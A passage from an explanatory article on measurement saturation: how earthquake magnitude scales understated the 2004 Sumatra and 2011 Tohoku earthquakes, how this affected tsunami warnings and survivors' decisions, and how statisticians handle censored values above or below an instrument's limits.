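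For moderate earthquakes, the corner is near the frequency of the waves that the scale measures. Those waves grow at a rate between these two extremes, roughly tenfold per unit of magnitude, which is why the old and new scales agree in this range. Sumatra's corner was much lower, near 0.002 swings per second. The 20-second waves used by the surface-wave scale have a frequency about 24 times higher than that, and the one-second waves used by the body-wave scale have a frequency about 480 times higher.

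### What the simple model leaves out

The model by itself predicts that readings will rise more slowly but never stop, because each further unit of moment magnitude adds half a unit to the reading. The real scales flatten more because they use the tallest swing on the seismogram, whereas the spectrum covers the whole record. A longer rupture produces more minutes of one-second shaking, but the tallest swing may come from a single patch of the fault and be no higher than before. Hanks and Kanamori conclude that beyond a certain size these scales measure the limits on how a small part of a fault can break, and are a poor measure of the earthquake as a whole.

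The model also assumes that large earthquakes are enlarged copies of small ones, which is only roughly true. In *Scaling relations for earthquake source parameters and magnitudes*, Geller found from data on 41 earthquakes that faults are usually about twice as long as they are wide, with a scatter of about a factor of two. The Sumatra fault was five or six times as long as it was wide.

Some earthquakes produce unusually weak or strong short waves for their size. California's Imperial Valley earthquake of 1940 had a local magnitude of 6.4 and a moment magnitude of 7.0, which Hanks and Kanamori attributed to weak one-second waves. The Point Mugu earthquake of 1973 had a higher local magnitude (5.9) than moment magnitude (5.3). A half-unit gap between two scales for a single earthquake is therefore weak evidence of saturation, especially if the earthquake is below the level where the scale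 flattens.

### Why the better figure takes longer

Small earthquakes produce so little long-period motion that background noise hides it, so a warning centre cannot avoid saturation by using long-period waves for every earthquake. It needs a procedure that works for frequent magnitude 5 earthquakes as well as for a magnitude 9.

Long waves also take time to record. One cycle can last 300 seconds, and the surface waves that carry much of the information travel at about 4 km per second, so they take nearly three hours to circle the Earth. Analysts then compute the seismograms that a fault of a given size and orientation would produce, and adjust the size and orientation until the computed seismograms match the recordings. This took hours in 2004, but seismologists have since adopted faster methods.

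### The earthquakes of 1952 to 1964

Saturation had already distorted the recorded magnitudes of the twentieth century's largest earthquakes. The table compares the two scales for three of them. Published values vary by one or two tenths of a magnitude unit between catalogues.

| Earthquake | Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) | Moment magnitude (Mw) | Moment, compared with an earthquake whose Mw equals this Ms |
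|---|---|---|---|
| Kamchatka, 1952 | about 8.2 | 9.0 | about 16 times |
| Chile, 1960 | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 32 times |
| Alaska, 1964 | 8.3 to 8.4 | 9.2 | about 16 to 22 times |

The Chilean value of 8.5 comes from *Magnitudes of great shallow earthquakes from 1953 to 1977*, in which Abe and Kanamori recalculated the surface-wave magnitudes of 30 earthquakes using the same procedure. It was the highest value for the period, but still only 8.5, even though the 1960 Chile earthquake is the largest ever recorded by instruments.

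The older scale greatly understates the difference in size between the Chilean earthquake and the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. San Francisco's surface-wave magnitude was about 8¼, only a quarter of a unit below Chile's. Hanks and Kanamori calculate its moment magnitude as 7.7, which is 1.8 units below Chile's. That difference means the Chilean earthquake had about 500 times the moment.

Some of the confusion in older lists comes from conversion between magnitude scales rather than from saturation. In *Magnitudes of great shallow earthquakes from 1904 to 1952*, Geller and Kanamori checked the original worksheets and found that a widely copied set of "revised" magnitudes was systematically higher than the set it replaced, because its compilers had converted the numbers from a different scale.

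The correction also changed estimates of past earthquake activity. When Kanamori estimated energy from seismic moment, the average energy released per year from 1950 to 1965 was more than ten times that of the periods before and after. All three earthquakes in the table fall within those 15 years. A curve based on surface-wave magnitudes would have looked entirely different.

### The figures for 26 December 2004

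The earthquake began at 00:59 UTC, which was 7:59 a.m. in northern Sumatra and 2:59 p.m. on Christmas Day in Hawaii. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, part of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued the first public bulletin. The times below come from NOAA's timeline (2004), corrected on 28 January 2005, and from a USGS account (2024) of the work at its earthquake centre in Colorado.

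| Time after the earthquake | Magnitude | Who | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8.0 | Tsunami centre, first bulletin | Mwp, a quick estimate from the earliest waves |
| 17 minutes | 6.2 | USGS, internal | Automatic body-wave magnitude |
| 27 minutes | 8.2 | USGS, internal | Automatic moment magnitude |
| 1 hour 5 minutes | 8.5 | Tsunami centre, second bulletin | Revision from later seismic waves |
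| 1 hour 23 minutes | 8.5 | USGS, public | Surface-wave magnitude |
| 4 hours 26 minutes | 8.9 | Harvard University | Moment magnitude from matching long-period seismograms |
| 6 hours 13 minutes | 8.9 | USGS, public | Harvard's figure |
| The following day | 9.0 | Harvard University | Revised match |

In February 2005 the seismologists Seth Stein and Emile Okal of Northwestern University raised the figure again, to 9.3, as *Sumatra earthquake three times larger than originally thought* (2005) reports. The "three times" in the title is the difference of 0.3 between 9.0 and 9.3, converted to moment. Menke and colleagues also use 9.3, Lay and Kanamori give 9.2, and USGS considers 9.1 the most suitable figure for tsunami studies, based on seismograms and measurements of ground movement. Even the best methods give magnitudes that differ by up to 0.2, a factor of two in moment, but all of them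 are far above 8.0.

The tsunami researcher Fryer (2005) explains in *Indian Ocean tsunami offers valuable lessons* that the first figure used only two minutes of the seismogram, while by his account the rupture lasted about six minutes. Anything after those two minutes could not affect the result. This limit comes from the length of the record used and differs from the effect of measuring at one fixed period.

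But the short window is probably only part of the explanation. Menke and colleagues give a rupture speed of 2.8 km per second for the southern part of the fault. At that speed, the rupture would have covered about 340 km in two minutes, more than a quarter of its final length. A quarter of the moment of a magnitude 9.2 earthquake still gives 8.8, and a tenth gives 8.5. The quick method presumably also missed much of the slow, long-period motion in the part of the rupture it did cover. Menke and colleagues show that estimates of Sumatra's moment fall off rapidly when they leave out the longest periods. That may also be why the automatic moment magnitude was only 8.2, even though the moment magnitude scale has no ceiling.

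The 6.2 is far below the level of about 7 at which the body-wave scale flattens, and an ordinary earthquake could easily have produced it. A saturated scale can give a reading below its maximum, so someone who looks only for readings near the maximum could miss the saturation. USGS did not publish this figure, and the automatic 8.2 replaced it ten minutes later.

The surface-wave magnitude of 8.5 should have been easier to recognise as a possible minimum, because Abe and Kanamori had given the same figure for the 1960 Chile earthquake, whose moment magnitude was 9.5. But few people had direct experience of earthquakes this large, since the last one of magnitude 9 or above had occurred 40 years earlier.

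USGS's account also describes the instruments as saturated and the first readings as off the charts. Some recordings may well have gone off scale, but the low magnitudes can be explained without this. The later figures also came from seismograms of the same earthquake.

### Why accounts of that day disagree

Many retellings contain wrong times because NOAA published two versions of its timeline. In the preliminary version, which NOAA (2004) posted on 29 December, the tsunami centre learned of casualties in Sri Lanka from news reports at about 5:30 p.m. Hawaii time, two and a half hours after the earthquake. In the corrected version, the first Reuters story appeared at 7:12 p.m., and a Sri Lankan navy commander called at about 9 p.m. instead of about 5:45.

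The correction matters for judging the staff because it shortens the time between their learning of a destructive tsunami and their warning the US embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius from nearly five hours to about three. Fryer, who wrote ten days before the correction, says the centre learned the true magnitude and that there had been a tsunami about an hour after its second bulletin. The corrected timeline puts both more than three hours after that bulletin.

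Accounts also differ on what led to the second bulletin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Tremor, Then a Sigh of Relief, Before the Cataclysm Rushed In*, a USGS scientist raised the magnitude to 8.5, and the result went automatically to Hawaii, where the centre's director decided to send the bulletin. The USGS says it released its public figure 18 minutes after that bulletin. Both accounts can be true if the centre received the number before the public did.

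### Who could have used a correct figure

Two of the three questions have fairly clear answers. The earthquake was well above the level at which the older scales flatten, and it lasted too long for the quick method. The tsunami centre also reported the low result as an ordinary estimate rather than a minimum. In its first bulletin, it listed "MAGNITUDE -- 8.0" among the preliminary parameters without explaining that for a very large earthquake the figure could only be too low. A reader would have expected an error in either direction. In the second bulletin, the centre gave 8.5 and mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre, the point on the surface above where the break began.

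Whether a correct magnitude would have changed what people did depends mostly on how far they were from the fault.

According to NOAA's corrected timeline, the first waves reached northern Sumatra and India's Nicobar Islands about 16 minutes after the earthquake, one minute after the first bulletin, although NOAA was still checking the arrival time. The Los Angeles Times reported that the wave reached the city of Banda Aceh about half an hour after the shaking. Even a perfect magnitude in the first bulletin would have given residents a few minutes at most, and the warning center in Hawaii had no way to reach them.

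Over 167,000 of the dead and missing were in Indonesia, nearly three quarters of the total. On coasts this close to the earthquake, the earthquake itself was the only warning that came fast enough. NOAA later reported that knowledge of tsunamis saved thousands of lives in places such as small island communities, where earlier generations had passed down stories about them. Elsewhere, people who did not recognise the signs walked out onto the exposed sea floor when the water drew back.

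The waves reached Sri Lanka, India and Thailand about an hour and three quarters after the earthquake and 90 minutes after the first bulletin. USGS counts about 61,000 deaths in the three countries. A correct early magnitude could have helped most there, because there was time to clear beaches if someone had given the order.

The tsunami centre would have interpreted a magnitude 9 earthquake differently from a magnitude 8. Menke and colleagues note that earthquakes of about magnitude 8 happen roughly once a year and don't usually send damaging waves across an ocean, while those of about magnitude 9 happen only a few times a century and can. According to the National Weather Service's *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004*, scientists at the time based tsunami warnings on an earthquake's location and magnitude, together with records of past events.

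In the Pacific, the centre could check the result against ocean measurements. The Los Angeles Times article *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* describes how, when a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck Alaska's Aleutian Islands in November 2002, ocean sensors helped NOAA confirm a tsunami that would be only about an inch high in Hawaii. In the Indian Ocean, the centre had data from only one tide gauge, in the Cocos Islands, and the first reading arrived almost four and a half hours after the earthquake. The low magnitude therefore did more harm than it would have in the Pacific, where other measurements could have contradicted it.

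The location was also misleading. Fryer says the staff knew where the break had started but not that it had run hundreds of miles north. From the starting point, it seemed that Sumatra would shelter Thailand and that any waves would head south-west into open ocean. Instead, they went west towards Sri Lanka and east towards Thailand. A correct magnitude would have shown that the break was long, since only a very long fault can produce a 9, but not which way it had gone.

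A larger number would also have had to reach someone who could act on it. India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives did not belong to the Pacific warning system. The Los Angeles Times reconstructed what officials in the three countries did that morning:

- In Sri Lanka, a meteorologist found the earthquake on the USGS website. His superior, Jayatilaka Banda, considered asking radio and television stations to put out an alert but felt that he lacked the authority without credible evidence of a threat. They were still discussing it when a colleague on the east coast telephoned to say that his town was under water.
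- In Thailand, officials saw the bulletin about a possible tsunami near the epicentre. They hesitated because a false alarm would have come at the height of the tourist season. Their first notice, an hour and 21 minutes after the earthquake, said only that people in parts of the country would feel it.
- In India, the air force received a distress call from its base on Car Nicobar, which the wave had struck. It sent transport planes but apparently did not alert civilian officials on the mainland. A government seismologist in Madras thought of a tsunami and telephoned New Delhi with his readings, but did not know enough to recommend anything.

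The low magnitude estimate most plausibly led to deaths in Sri Lanka, where Banda was waiting for evidence and an early report of a magnitude 9 might have been enough. A correct figure would also have made a false alarm seem less likely to the Thai officials, though they had little time and no practised way to evacuate the beaches. It would probably have mattered least in India, where the air force already had a direct report of the wave and did not pass it on. Similarly, managers at Chernobyl already had eyewitness reports that the reactor had been destroyed.

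A nearly correct magnitude arrived in time for the most distant coasts. Harvard's figure of 8.9 came almost three hours before the waves neared Madagascar and northern Somalia. The tsunami centre called the Australian weather bureau half an hour after receiving the figure, but according to NOAA's timeline, it did not speak to the US embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius until 10:15 p.m. Hawaii time, after the waves had crossed Mauritius.

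The Los Angeles Times credits warnings with saving lives in Somalia and in Kenya, where officials closed beaches and only one person died. Kenya is farther south, so a late warning could still have worked there. A warning is less likely to have helped on the north-east coast of Somalia, which the waves were reaching as the embassies joined the call. The long delay after Harvard's figure came from having to work out whom to telephone, and a more accurate magnitude would not have shortened it by much.

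The effect of the magnitude is also hard to separate from that of the news. The centre learned of the destruction from Reuters 13 minutes before Harvard's figure arrived, so its later calls do not show what the staff would have done with the number alone. Menke and colleagues say that inadequate emergency planning worldwide arguably affected the humanitarian response more than the low magnitudes did. NOAA says that experts had raised the need for tsunami warnings outside the Pacific since 1985, with little result.

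A second large earthquake struck the neighbouring section of the fault on 28 March 2005. Its moment magnitude was about 8.5, the same figure the centre had given for the December earthquake in its second bulletin. This time the centre raised the possibility of a tsunami after 19 minutes instead of 65, according to the blog Tsunami Lessons (2005). The centre's director told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2005) that countries in the region had received the bulletin and been able to act on it.

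The tsunami was much smaller than expected, so nobody can say how many people the warning would have saved. A better early magnitude may partly explain the faster response, but scientists at the centre thought greater awareness of tsunamis was the main difference. One said that before December they could have shouted "tsunami" and nobody around the Indian Ocean would have known what to do.

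## The magnitude of 7.9 for the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and the low tsunami warnings

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a fault ruptured under the sea off Tohoku, the north-eastern part of Japan's main island. The earthquake had a moment magnitude of 9.0, the largest that instruments had recorded in Japan. A year later, officials counted 16,278 dead and 2,994 missing from the earthquake, its aftershocks and the tsunami, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Report on the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2012).

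The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issues the country's tsunami warnings. Three minutes after the earthquake, it put the magnitude at 7.9 and forecast waves of 6 metres for Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres for neighbouring Iwate and Fukushima. Tide gauges in all three prefectures recorded at least 8 metres before their data stopped. An earthquake with a moment magnitude of 7.9 has about a forty-fifth of the moment of a 9.0.

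In 2004, most countries around the Indian Ocean had no system for issuing tsunami warnings based on an earthquake's magnitude. Japan had a fast, well-tested system in 2011, and its government later asked survivors what they had heard and how they had reacted. Tohoku therefore provides much better evidence than Sumatra of how a low magnitude estimate affects people's decisions.

### From a magnitude to a wave height

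Japan's tsunami warnings have to be fast. About 40% of the earthquakes near Japan that have caused tsunami damage or led to a tsunami forecast began in areas from which waves reach the coast within 20 minutes, according to JMA's *Improving Tsunami Warnings* (2012), a set of training slides in Japanese. In 1993 a tsunami reached the coast of Hokkaido before the warning did, and JMA then set itself a target of issuing warnings in about three minutes.

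Three minutes is too short to simulate a tsunami, so JMA had run the simulations beforehand. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) describes the procedure:

1. About 280 seismometers send their data to JMA in real time, and its system calculates the earthquake's location and magnitude.
2. The system searches a database of simulated tsunamis, each for an earthquake of a given place and size, and selects the closest match.
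3. The stored result supplies a wave height and an arrival time for each of the 66 regions into which JMA divides the coast.
4. JMA issues the warning, then updates it as better magnitudes and sea-level measurements come in.

The database held more than 100,000 simulations, as Ozaki (2011) reports in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*. If the estimated magnitude was too low, however, the system retrieved an accurate simulation of a smaller earthquake. According to JMA's Japanese-language review of the warnings, an estimate of 8.8 at three minutes would have produced a forecast of 10 metres or more along the whole coast from Aomori, north of Iwate, to Chiba, near Tokyo.

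The staff had good reason to trust the system. JMA checked 33 sets of warnings and advisories from April 1999 to June 2011. For earthquakes from the upper magnitude 6 range to nearly 8, the highest wave in a region hardly ever exceeded the first forecast, and most errors were overestimates. However, JMA admits that it had not explained clearly enough how rough the forecasts were. Within one region, or even one bay, the actual height can range from half to twice the forecast, so waves could reach 6 metres in some places under a "3 m" forecast even when the magnitude was right.

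### The timeline on 11 March

This table combines the times in JMA's review and its 2013 account with those in Ozaki's article.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake begins |
| 14:49 | JMA calculates a magnitude of 7.9 and issues the first warning; the forecast heights follow at 14:50 |
| About 14:58 | A pressure gauge on the seabed off Kamaishi, in Iwate, registers an abnormal change |
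| 14:59 | JMA reports a first wave of 0.2 m at Ofunato, in Iwate |
| About 15:01 | Staff discover that they cannot calculate a moment magnitude from Japanese seismometers |
| About 15:10 | The sea rises steeply at buoys off the coast |
| 15:14 | JMA raises the forecasts |
| 15:30 | JMA raises them again, at about the time the first large waves reach the Tohoku coast |
| About 15:40 | JMA obtains a moment magnitude of 8.8 from seismometers abroad |
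| 16:00 | JMA announces a revised magnitude of 8.4 on its fast scale |
| 17:30 | JMA announces the 8.8 |
| 13 March | JMA revises the moment magnitude to 9.0 |

JMA relied on GPS buoys for the upgrades at 15:14 and 15:30. These buoys float 10 to 20 km from the shore and use satellite positioning to measure the height of the sea. A tsunami committee of Japanese civil engineers lists readings of 6.3 metres off Miyako and 6.7 metres off Kamaishi at 15:12, two minutes before the first upgrade. The magnitude no longer affected the forecast because JMA was using measurements of the tsunami.

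| Prefecture | Forecast at 14:50 | Forecast at 15:14 | Forecast at 15:31 | Highest tide-gauge readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwate | 3 m | 6 m | 10 m or more | Miyako 8.5 m or higher; Ofunato 8.0 m or higher |
| Miyagi | 6 m | 10 m or more | 10 m or more | Ayukawa 8.6 m or higher |
| Fukushima | 3 m | 6 m | 10 m or more | Soma 9.3 m or higher |

JMA's own accounts differ on when it determined the magnitude of 8.8. Ozaki, who worked there, gives the time as 17:30. According to the 2013 account, JMA determined it about 50 minutes after the earthquake but postponed its release until 17:48 because updating the warnings came first. The Japanese review supports the earlier time, with the calculation at about 15:40 and the press announcement at 17:30. It also reports that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii sent JMA the same value at 15:43. Ozaki probably gave the time of the announcement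 as the time of the calculation. Either time was too late to help with the first waves, and JMA never used the figure for a warning.

### The scale, the seismometers and the tide gauges

Three sets of measurements failed that afternoon, and only one of them produced the 7.9.

JMA calculates its fast magnitude, Mj, from the largest swing that strong-motion instruments record at periods of up to about five seconds. Like the older scales described above, Mj hardly rises for earthquakes much larger than magnitude 8. The instruments themselves worked. JMA later calculated ground displacement from accelerometer recordings of the earthquake, and this method gave a moment magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds. The recordings therefore contained the information needed for a much better first warning before JMA issued the one it did, but JMA had no method in operation that could extract that information.

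Scale saturation may not explain the whole error. When JMA recalculated Mj, it got 8.4, so the first figure was 0.5 too low even on that scale. The remaining 0.6 is the difference between Mj and the moment magnitude. The error of 0.5 may have arisen because JMA calculated the first figure so quickly. The Japanese journal *Fire Science and Information* gives the duration of the rupture as nearly five minutes, in which case the fault was still moving when JMA made its first calculation. Ozaki cites about three minutes, but even then the later waves had little time to reach the more distant seismometers. A short recording and a saturating scale had also both lowered the first estimate for the Sumatra earthquake.

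JMA knew about the weakness of Mj and had a second step to correct it. About 15 minutes after an earthquake, it normally calculates a moment magnitude from broadband seismometers, which also record very slow waves with periods of tens of seconds or more. Strong shaking close to the source can exceed the range of these sensitive instruments and clip the record, cutting off the tops of the waves. In earlier earthquakes JMA had always been able to use Japanese stations farther away, but in the Tohoku earthquake nearly every broadband seismometer in the country clipped.

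This was instrument saturation, as with the dosimeters at Chernobyl, but here it delayed the estimate of the earthquake's size instead of distorting it. JMA could not calculate a magnitude from the clipped records, so its staff switched at once to data from abroad and obtained one at about 15:40, nearly 40 minutes later than planned. JMA had relied on these instruments as a safeguard against the saturation of its magnitude scale, but the earthquake exceeded the limits of both.

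The tide gauges on the coast failed last. Their records break off during the tsunami, so their highest readings are only minimums for its height. The gauge at Ofunato recorded 8.0 metres, but surveyors later found traces of water up to 16 metres high nearby. In *Problems with the Tsunami Warnings and How to Improve Them* (2012), JMA lists the causes of failure at six of its own stations: the tsunami carried off only three, instruments failed at two, and one lost its communication line. JMA later recovered recordings from Ofunato, Miyako and Ayukawa that ran slightly longer than the transmitted data, but these also ended too soon to show the full height.

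JMA reported the gauge readings correctly, with "or higher" after each number. The gauges were lost after the first warning was issued, so their loss did not make that warning too low. According to Ozaki, the loss mainly made it harder to decide when to change or lift the warnings, which remained in force in some form for more than two days.

### Why nobody doubted the 7.9

The estimate of 7.9 seemed right because JMA was expecting an earthquake almost exactly like that. A government committee of seismologists had forecast one of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, or about 8.0 if a neighbouring section of the fault near the deep-sea trench broke with it. The location and estimated magnitude both closely matched the larger forecast. This was weak evidence that the estimate was correct, because the scale would have given a similar figure for a much larger earthquake.

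The staff looked for signs of a larger earthquake. According to the review, they saw no unusually strong long-period waves and no sign that the waves were still growing, so they concluded that Mj described the earthquake properly. JMA's later comparison with the magnitude 8.0 Tokachi earthquake of 2003 suggests why they missed the signs. The two earthquakes look much the same at a period of about six seconds and differ greatly only at around 200 seconds, a difference that someone looking at the ordinary recordings under pressure could easily have overlooked.

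JMA's separate system for warning people of strong shaking calculated a magnitude of 8.1 about 105 seconds after it detected the earthquake. The staff did not use this figure for the tsunami warning because the earthquake's calculated position lay slightly outside the area where the system could locate earthquakes reliably. Using it would probably have made little difference, because it was close to 7.9 and JMA says that this system also underestimates the magnitude of the largest earthquakes. Comparing the two figures might even have made the staff more confident in the wrong magnitude.

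Disaster officials outside JMA also assumed that the expected Miyagi earthquake had struck. Yoshiaki Kawata, a disaster researcher at Kansai University, writes in *The Great East Japan Earthquake and Future Tsunami Evacuation Measures* that almost all the disaster officials in Iwate, Miyagi and the city of Sendai believed this, and that the magnitude of 7.9 and the forecast tsunami heights made them more certain.

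JMA had considered that several sections of a fault might break together, but mainly farther south-west, in the Tokai, Tonankai and Nankai areas. There too, it planned to base the first warning on Mj and correct it soon afterwards using the moment magnitude. It was also developing a faster way to recognise such earthquakes, but had not finished it by March 2011.

### The observatory that had the right magnitude

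JMA's Matsushiro Seismological Observatory in Nagano calculated the correct magnitude in ten minutes. The Asahi Shimbun newspaper first reported this, and Segawa describes it in *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*. In 2001 the observatory had developed a quick method for measuring large overseas earthquakes using data from the internet. On 11 March the method produced a magnitude of 8.9 after seven minutes and 9.0 after ten.

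Nobody used the result. The observatory had been sending its figures for overseas earthquakes to headquarters in Tokyo since 2005, but it measured Japanese earthquakes only on a trial basis. An official told the newspaper that the result was outside the normal routine, and that headquarters could not have used it even if someone had passed it on.

The Matsushiro method has large margins of error, and a magnitude of 9.0 from an experimental system would have contradicted both the official figure and seismologists' expectations, so it does not follow that JMA had the answer and ignored it. But during a trial in December 2004, the method gave 8.8 for the Sumatra earthquake after about 15 minutes, more than four hours before Harvard reached a similar figure. Two good results do not prove that a method is reliable, but they were probably enough to justify a telephone call. In June 2011 JMA decided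 to include the observatory's estimates for Japanese earthquakes in its assessments.

A magnitude estimate of 9.0 at 14:56 would have come too late for the first warning but 18 minutes before the first upgrade. Data from the seabed pressure gauge off Kamaishi could also have supported an earlier upgrade, at about 14:58. JMA was receiving the data but had no established way to separate the tsunami from the disturbance caused by the earthquake itself, or to convert the pressure into a wave height at the coast. People who received an upgrade at about 15:00 would have had roughly half an hour before the first large waves.

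### What survivors thought of the forecasts

In July 2011 the Cabinet Office, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency and JMA interviewed 870 survivors in temporary housing and shelters (391 in Iwate, 385 in Miyagi and 94 in Fukushima). Only 51% had received any tsunami information or call to evacuate before leaving. Interviewers also asked those who had heard a forecast height what they had thought of it. The three agencies published the answers in *Interview Survey on Tsunami Warnings and Tsunami Information*.

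| Prefecture | First forecast | People who had heard a forecast height | Decided to evacuate | Thought evacuation unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwate | 3 m | 93 | 65% | 31% |
| Miyagi | 6 m | 82 | 83% | 15% |
| Fukushima | 3 m | 14 | 12 people | 2 people |

The difference between Iwate and Miyagi is the best available evidence that the forecast height itself mattered. People in Iwate, where the first forecast was half as high, were twice as likely to think they could stay. A gap this size in samples of 93 and 82 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, because in the agencies' *Analysis of Results* (2011), 82% of respondents in Iwate said their neighbourhood had held tsunami drills, compared with 46% in Miyagi. But the prefectures may differ in other ways, such as the height of the seawalls, and some people had heard a later forecast rather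 than the first.

A forecast of 3 metres could reassure people living behind a seawall. Kawata thinks it was natural for people to expect the walls to hold back waves of 3 or 6 metres. He cites a transport ministry survey in which 38.6% of residents who knew of the 3-metre forecast expected an even smaller wave.

Past forecasts had encouraged people to discount tsunami warnings. In a Mitsubishi Research Institute survey of 303 people, one reason given for ignoring the loudspeaker announcements was that the 2010 tsunami from Chile had been only 50 centimetres high after a forecast of 3 metres. People who reasoned this way would not have believed a forecast of 6 metres, even if it had been correct. JMA's habit of forecasting high to be safe after ordinary earthquakes may therefore have weakened its 2011 warning. A forecast of "10 m or more" might still have frightened these people, since even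 half of that is well above 3 metres.

The report of a 0.2-metre first wave at Ofunato probably affected fewer people. JMA believes it led some people to delay or break off their evacuation, but in the full tabulations of the government survey, only 6% (about 27) of the 445 people who had received any information had heard the height of the first wave. Unlike the magnitude of 7.9, the gauge reading was correct, but some people mistook the first wave for the largest.

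### Reasons to doubt that the forecasts mattered most

The first warning, issued at 14:49, put Iwate, Miyagi and Fukushima in JMA's highest category, "Major Tsunami", which covered all forecast heights of 3 metres or more. The correct magnitude would have changed the forecast heights for these prefectures but not their category. Anyone who followed the rule of leaving when a major warning came had all the information they needed. About 80% of the 369 survivors who had heard the major warning felt they needed to evacuate.

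Farther along the coast, the low magnitude did affect the warning category. The first forecast for the Pacific coast of Aomori was 1 metre, one category below a major warning. JMA added Aomori, Ibaraki and part of Chiba to the major warning at 15:14, but would have included them all from the beginning if its first magnitude estimate had been 8.8.

Many people did not wait for a warning, and 496 of the 870 respondents evacuated as soon as the shaking stopped. The survey also asked 763 people who had left immediately or after finishing something else what had first made them think of leaving. They could give more than one answer, and 48% named the strong shaking, 20% said relatives or neighbours had urged them to leave, and 16% named the tsunami warning. A better forecast could not have made much difference to people who had already left.

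Those who stayed longer mostly had other reasons. Another 267 people did something else before leaving, most often going home or fetching relatives. A further 94 were still busy when the tsunami approached. Many of them said that earlier earthquakes had brought no tsunami, or that they had not thought of one at all. Roughly 2% or less of the 361 people in the two groups blamed the forecast height, and roughly 2% or less blamed the small first wave. The water swept away 28% of the 94, but only 1% of those who had left at once.

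These surveys covered only survivors, so they exclude anyone who heard "3 m", stayed at home and drowned. They probably include too many people who left early and too few who trusted the forecast, so the true effect may have been larger. The interviews also took place four months after the tsunami, and knowing how high the waves had been may have changed how some people remembered their first reaction.

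About 43 of the 870 survivors surveyed, or 5%, had heard a forecast height and thought that they did not need to leave. About half a million people lived in the area that the tsunami flooded, and 5% of them would be 25,000. This figure is rough, and it is not an estimate of deaths. The sample was not random, many of those 25,000 would have left anyway, and some would have doubted a higher forecast too. But the figure suggests that the low forecasts misled a substantial number of people, even though most of the population never heard them.

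### Why the first number mattered more than the corrections

The upgrades reached far fewer people than they should have. Only about a third of the 394 survivors interviewed had learned before the tsunami came that JMA had raised its forecast (37% in Iwate, 26% in Miyagi and 43% in Fukushima).

JMA's review gives power cuts as a main reason why people missed the upgrade. The electricity failed during the shaking for 57% of the 870 respondents and immediately afterwards for another 11%, which put most televisions out of use. Of the people who heard the major warning, 7% got it from television and 52% from their town's emergency loudspeakers. But when interviewers asked why people had missed the upgrade, only 9% in Iwate and 12% in Miyagi said their television or radio had no power, while 44% and 47% said they had been too busy evacuating to follow the news. Missing the upgrade did no harm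 to people already heading for high ground, but it could be fatal for those who had heard "3 m" and stayed.

The saturation of the fast scale was therefore more serious than the clipping of the seismometers. If the broadband instruments had worked, JMA could have issued a better forecast soon after 15:00, but most people would probably have missed it, as they missed the one at 15:14. They would probably also have missed a forecast based on the unused figure from Matsushiro. To reach nearly everyone who heard any forecast, JMA needed a higher magnitude in the first three minutes, when the only scale it had could not measure an earthquake that large.

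## What a reading at the ceiling says about the true value

A reading at the ceiling means the true value is at least that high. Records of how often larger events happen give some idea of how much higher it may be. Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies above (or below) a limit.

### Averaging censored values

Suppose a rain gauge overflows at 100 mm. Over eight storms, the observer records 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 mm, and "100 or more" twice.

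If she counts each overflow as exactly 100 mm, the total is 440 mm and the average is 55 mm per storm. Like the kitchen-scale average, this is too low, and leaving the overflows out lowers it further, to 40 mm. The median, halfway between 40 and 60, is 50 mm. It is correct however much rain the gauge missed, because the two storms that overflowed it would still be the biggest.

Laboratories have the same problem at the bottom of a scale, when the amount of a pollutant is too small to detect. Many researchers record such results as zero, the detection limit or half that limit. Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, argues against this because the invented values can hide real differences or create false ones. *Source apportionment of eleven trace metals across six São Paulo river basins* describes a Brazilian database that stores the detection limit as if it were the measured value. About 86%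 of the mercury records were below the limit, so an apparent decline in mercury may only reflect a change in how laboratories detected it.

According to *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution*, the damage can be negligible if few samples fall below the detection limit and the limit is low compared with most of the measurements. The error can be larger at the top of a scale, because a value above the ceiling can be many times larger than the ceiling, while an undetected concentration must lie between zero and the limit.

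### Tobin's model and survival analysis

In 1958 the economist James Tobin modelled household spending on durable goods, which cannot fall below zero. Amemiya describes his model as the first of its kind in economics, though engineers and biologists developed similar ones. The textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables* gives the example of car purchases, where buyers spend varying amounts and everyone else spends $0. Fitting a straight line to all the households as if the zeros were ordinary values gives a misleading estimate of how spending relates to income.

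Tobin's model assumes an underlying quantity that can go below the limit, although the recorded spending cannot:

underlying value = a + b × income + random variation

recorded value = the underlying value if it is above 0, otherwise 0

The analyst then looks for the values of a and b that make the whole data set most probable. An exact record contributes the probability density at the recorded value, and a censored record contributes the probability of all values beyond the limit.

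The same principle works for the rain gauge. Assume that storm totals follow an exponential distribution with mean θ, in which larger storms become steadily rarer. Each exact reading x contributes (1/θ) × e^(−x/θ), and each overflow contributes e^(−100/θ). Multiplying all eight together gives:

θ^(−6) × e^(−440/θ)

The likelihood is largest when θ = 440/6, or about 73 mm. This estimate depends on the exponential assumption and implies that the two overflowing storms averaged about 173 mm.

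Survival analysis uses censored values to study how long patients live. A patient who is still alive when a study ends has survived for at least that long. Suppose that two of ten patients die in the first year, four leave the study alive at the end of that year, and one of the remaining four dies in the second. The Kaplan–Meier method, also from 1958, multiplies the survival rates for each year among the patients still under observation:

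8/10 × 3/4 = 60%

Dropping the four who left would give a two-year survival rate of 50%, and counting them as dead would give 30%. But if every observation stops at the same ceiling, the Kaplan–Meier curve stops there too, and any estimate beyond that point has to come from an assumption or from other data.

Statisticians call a record truncated when it omits values beyond the limit. Delhi's pollution index omitted the hours above 1,000 µg/m³. An analyst who knows how many hours are missing, and why, can add them back as censored values.

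### How far above the ceiling

The likely excess over a ceiling depends on how quickly larger events become rarer. For earthquakes, the usual starting point is the Gutenberg–Richter law:

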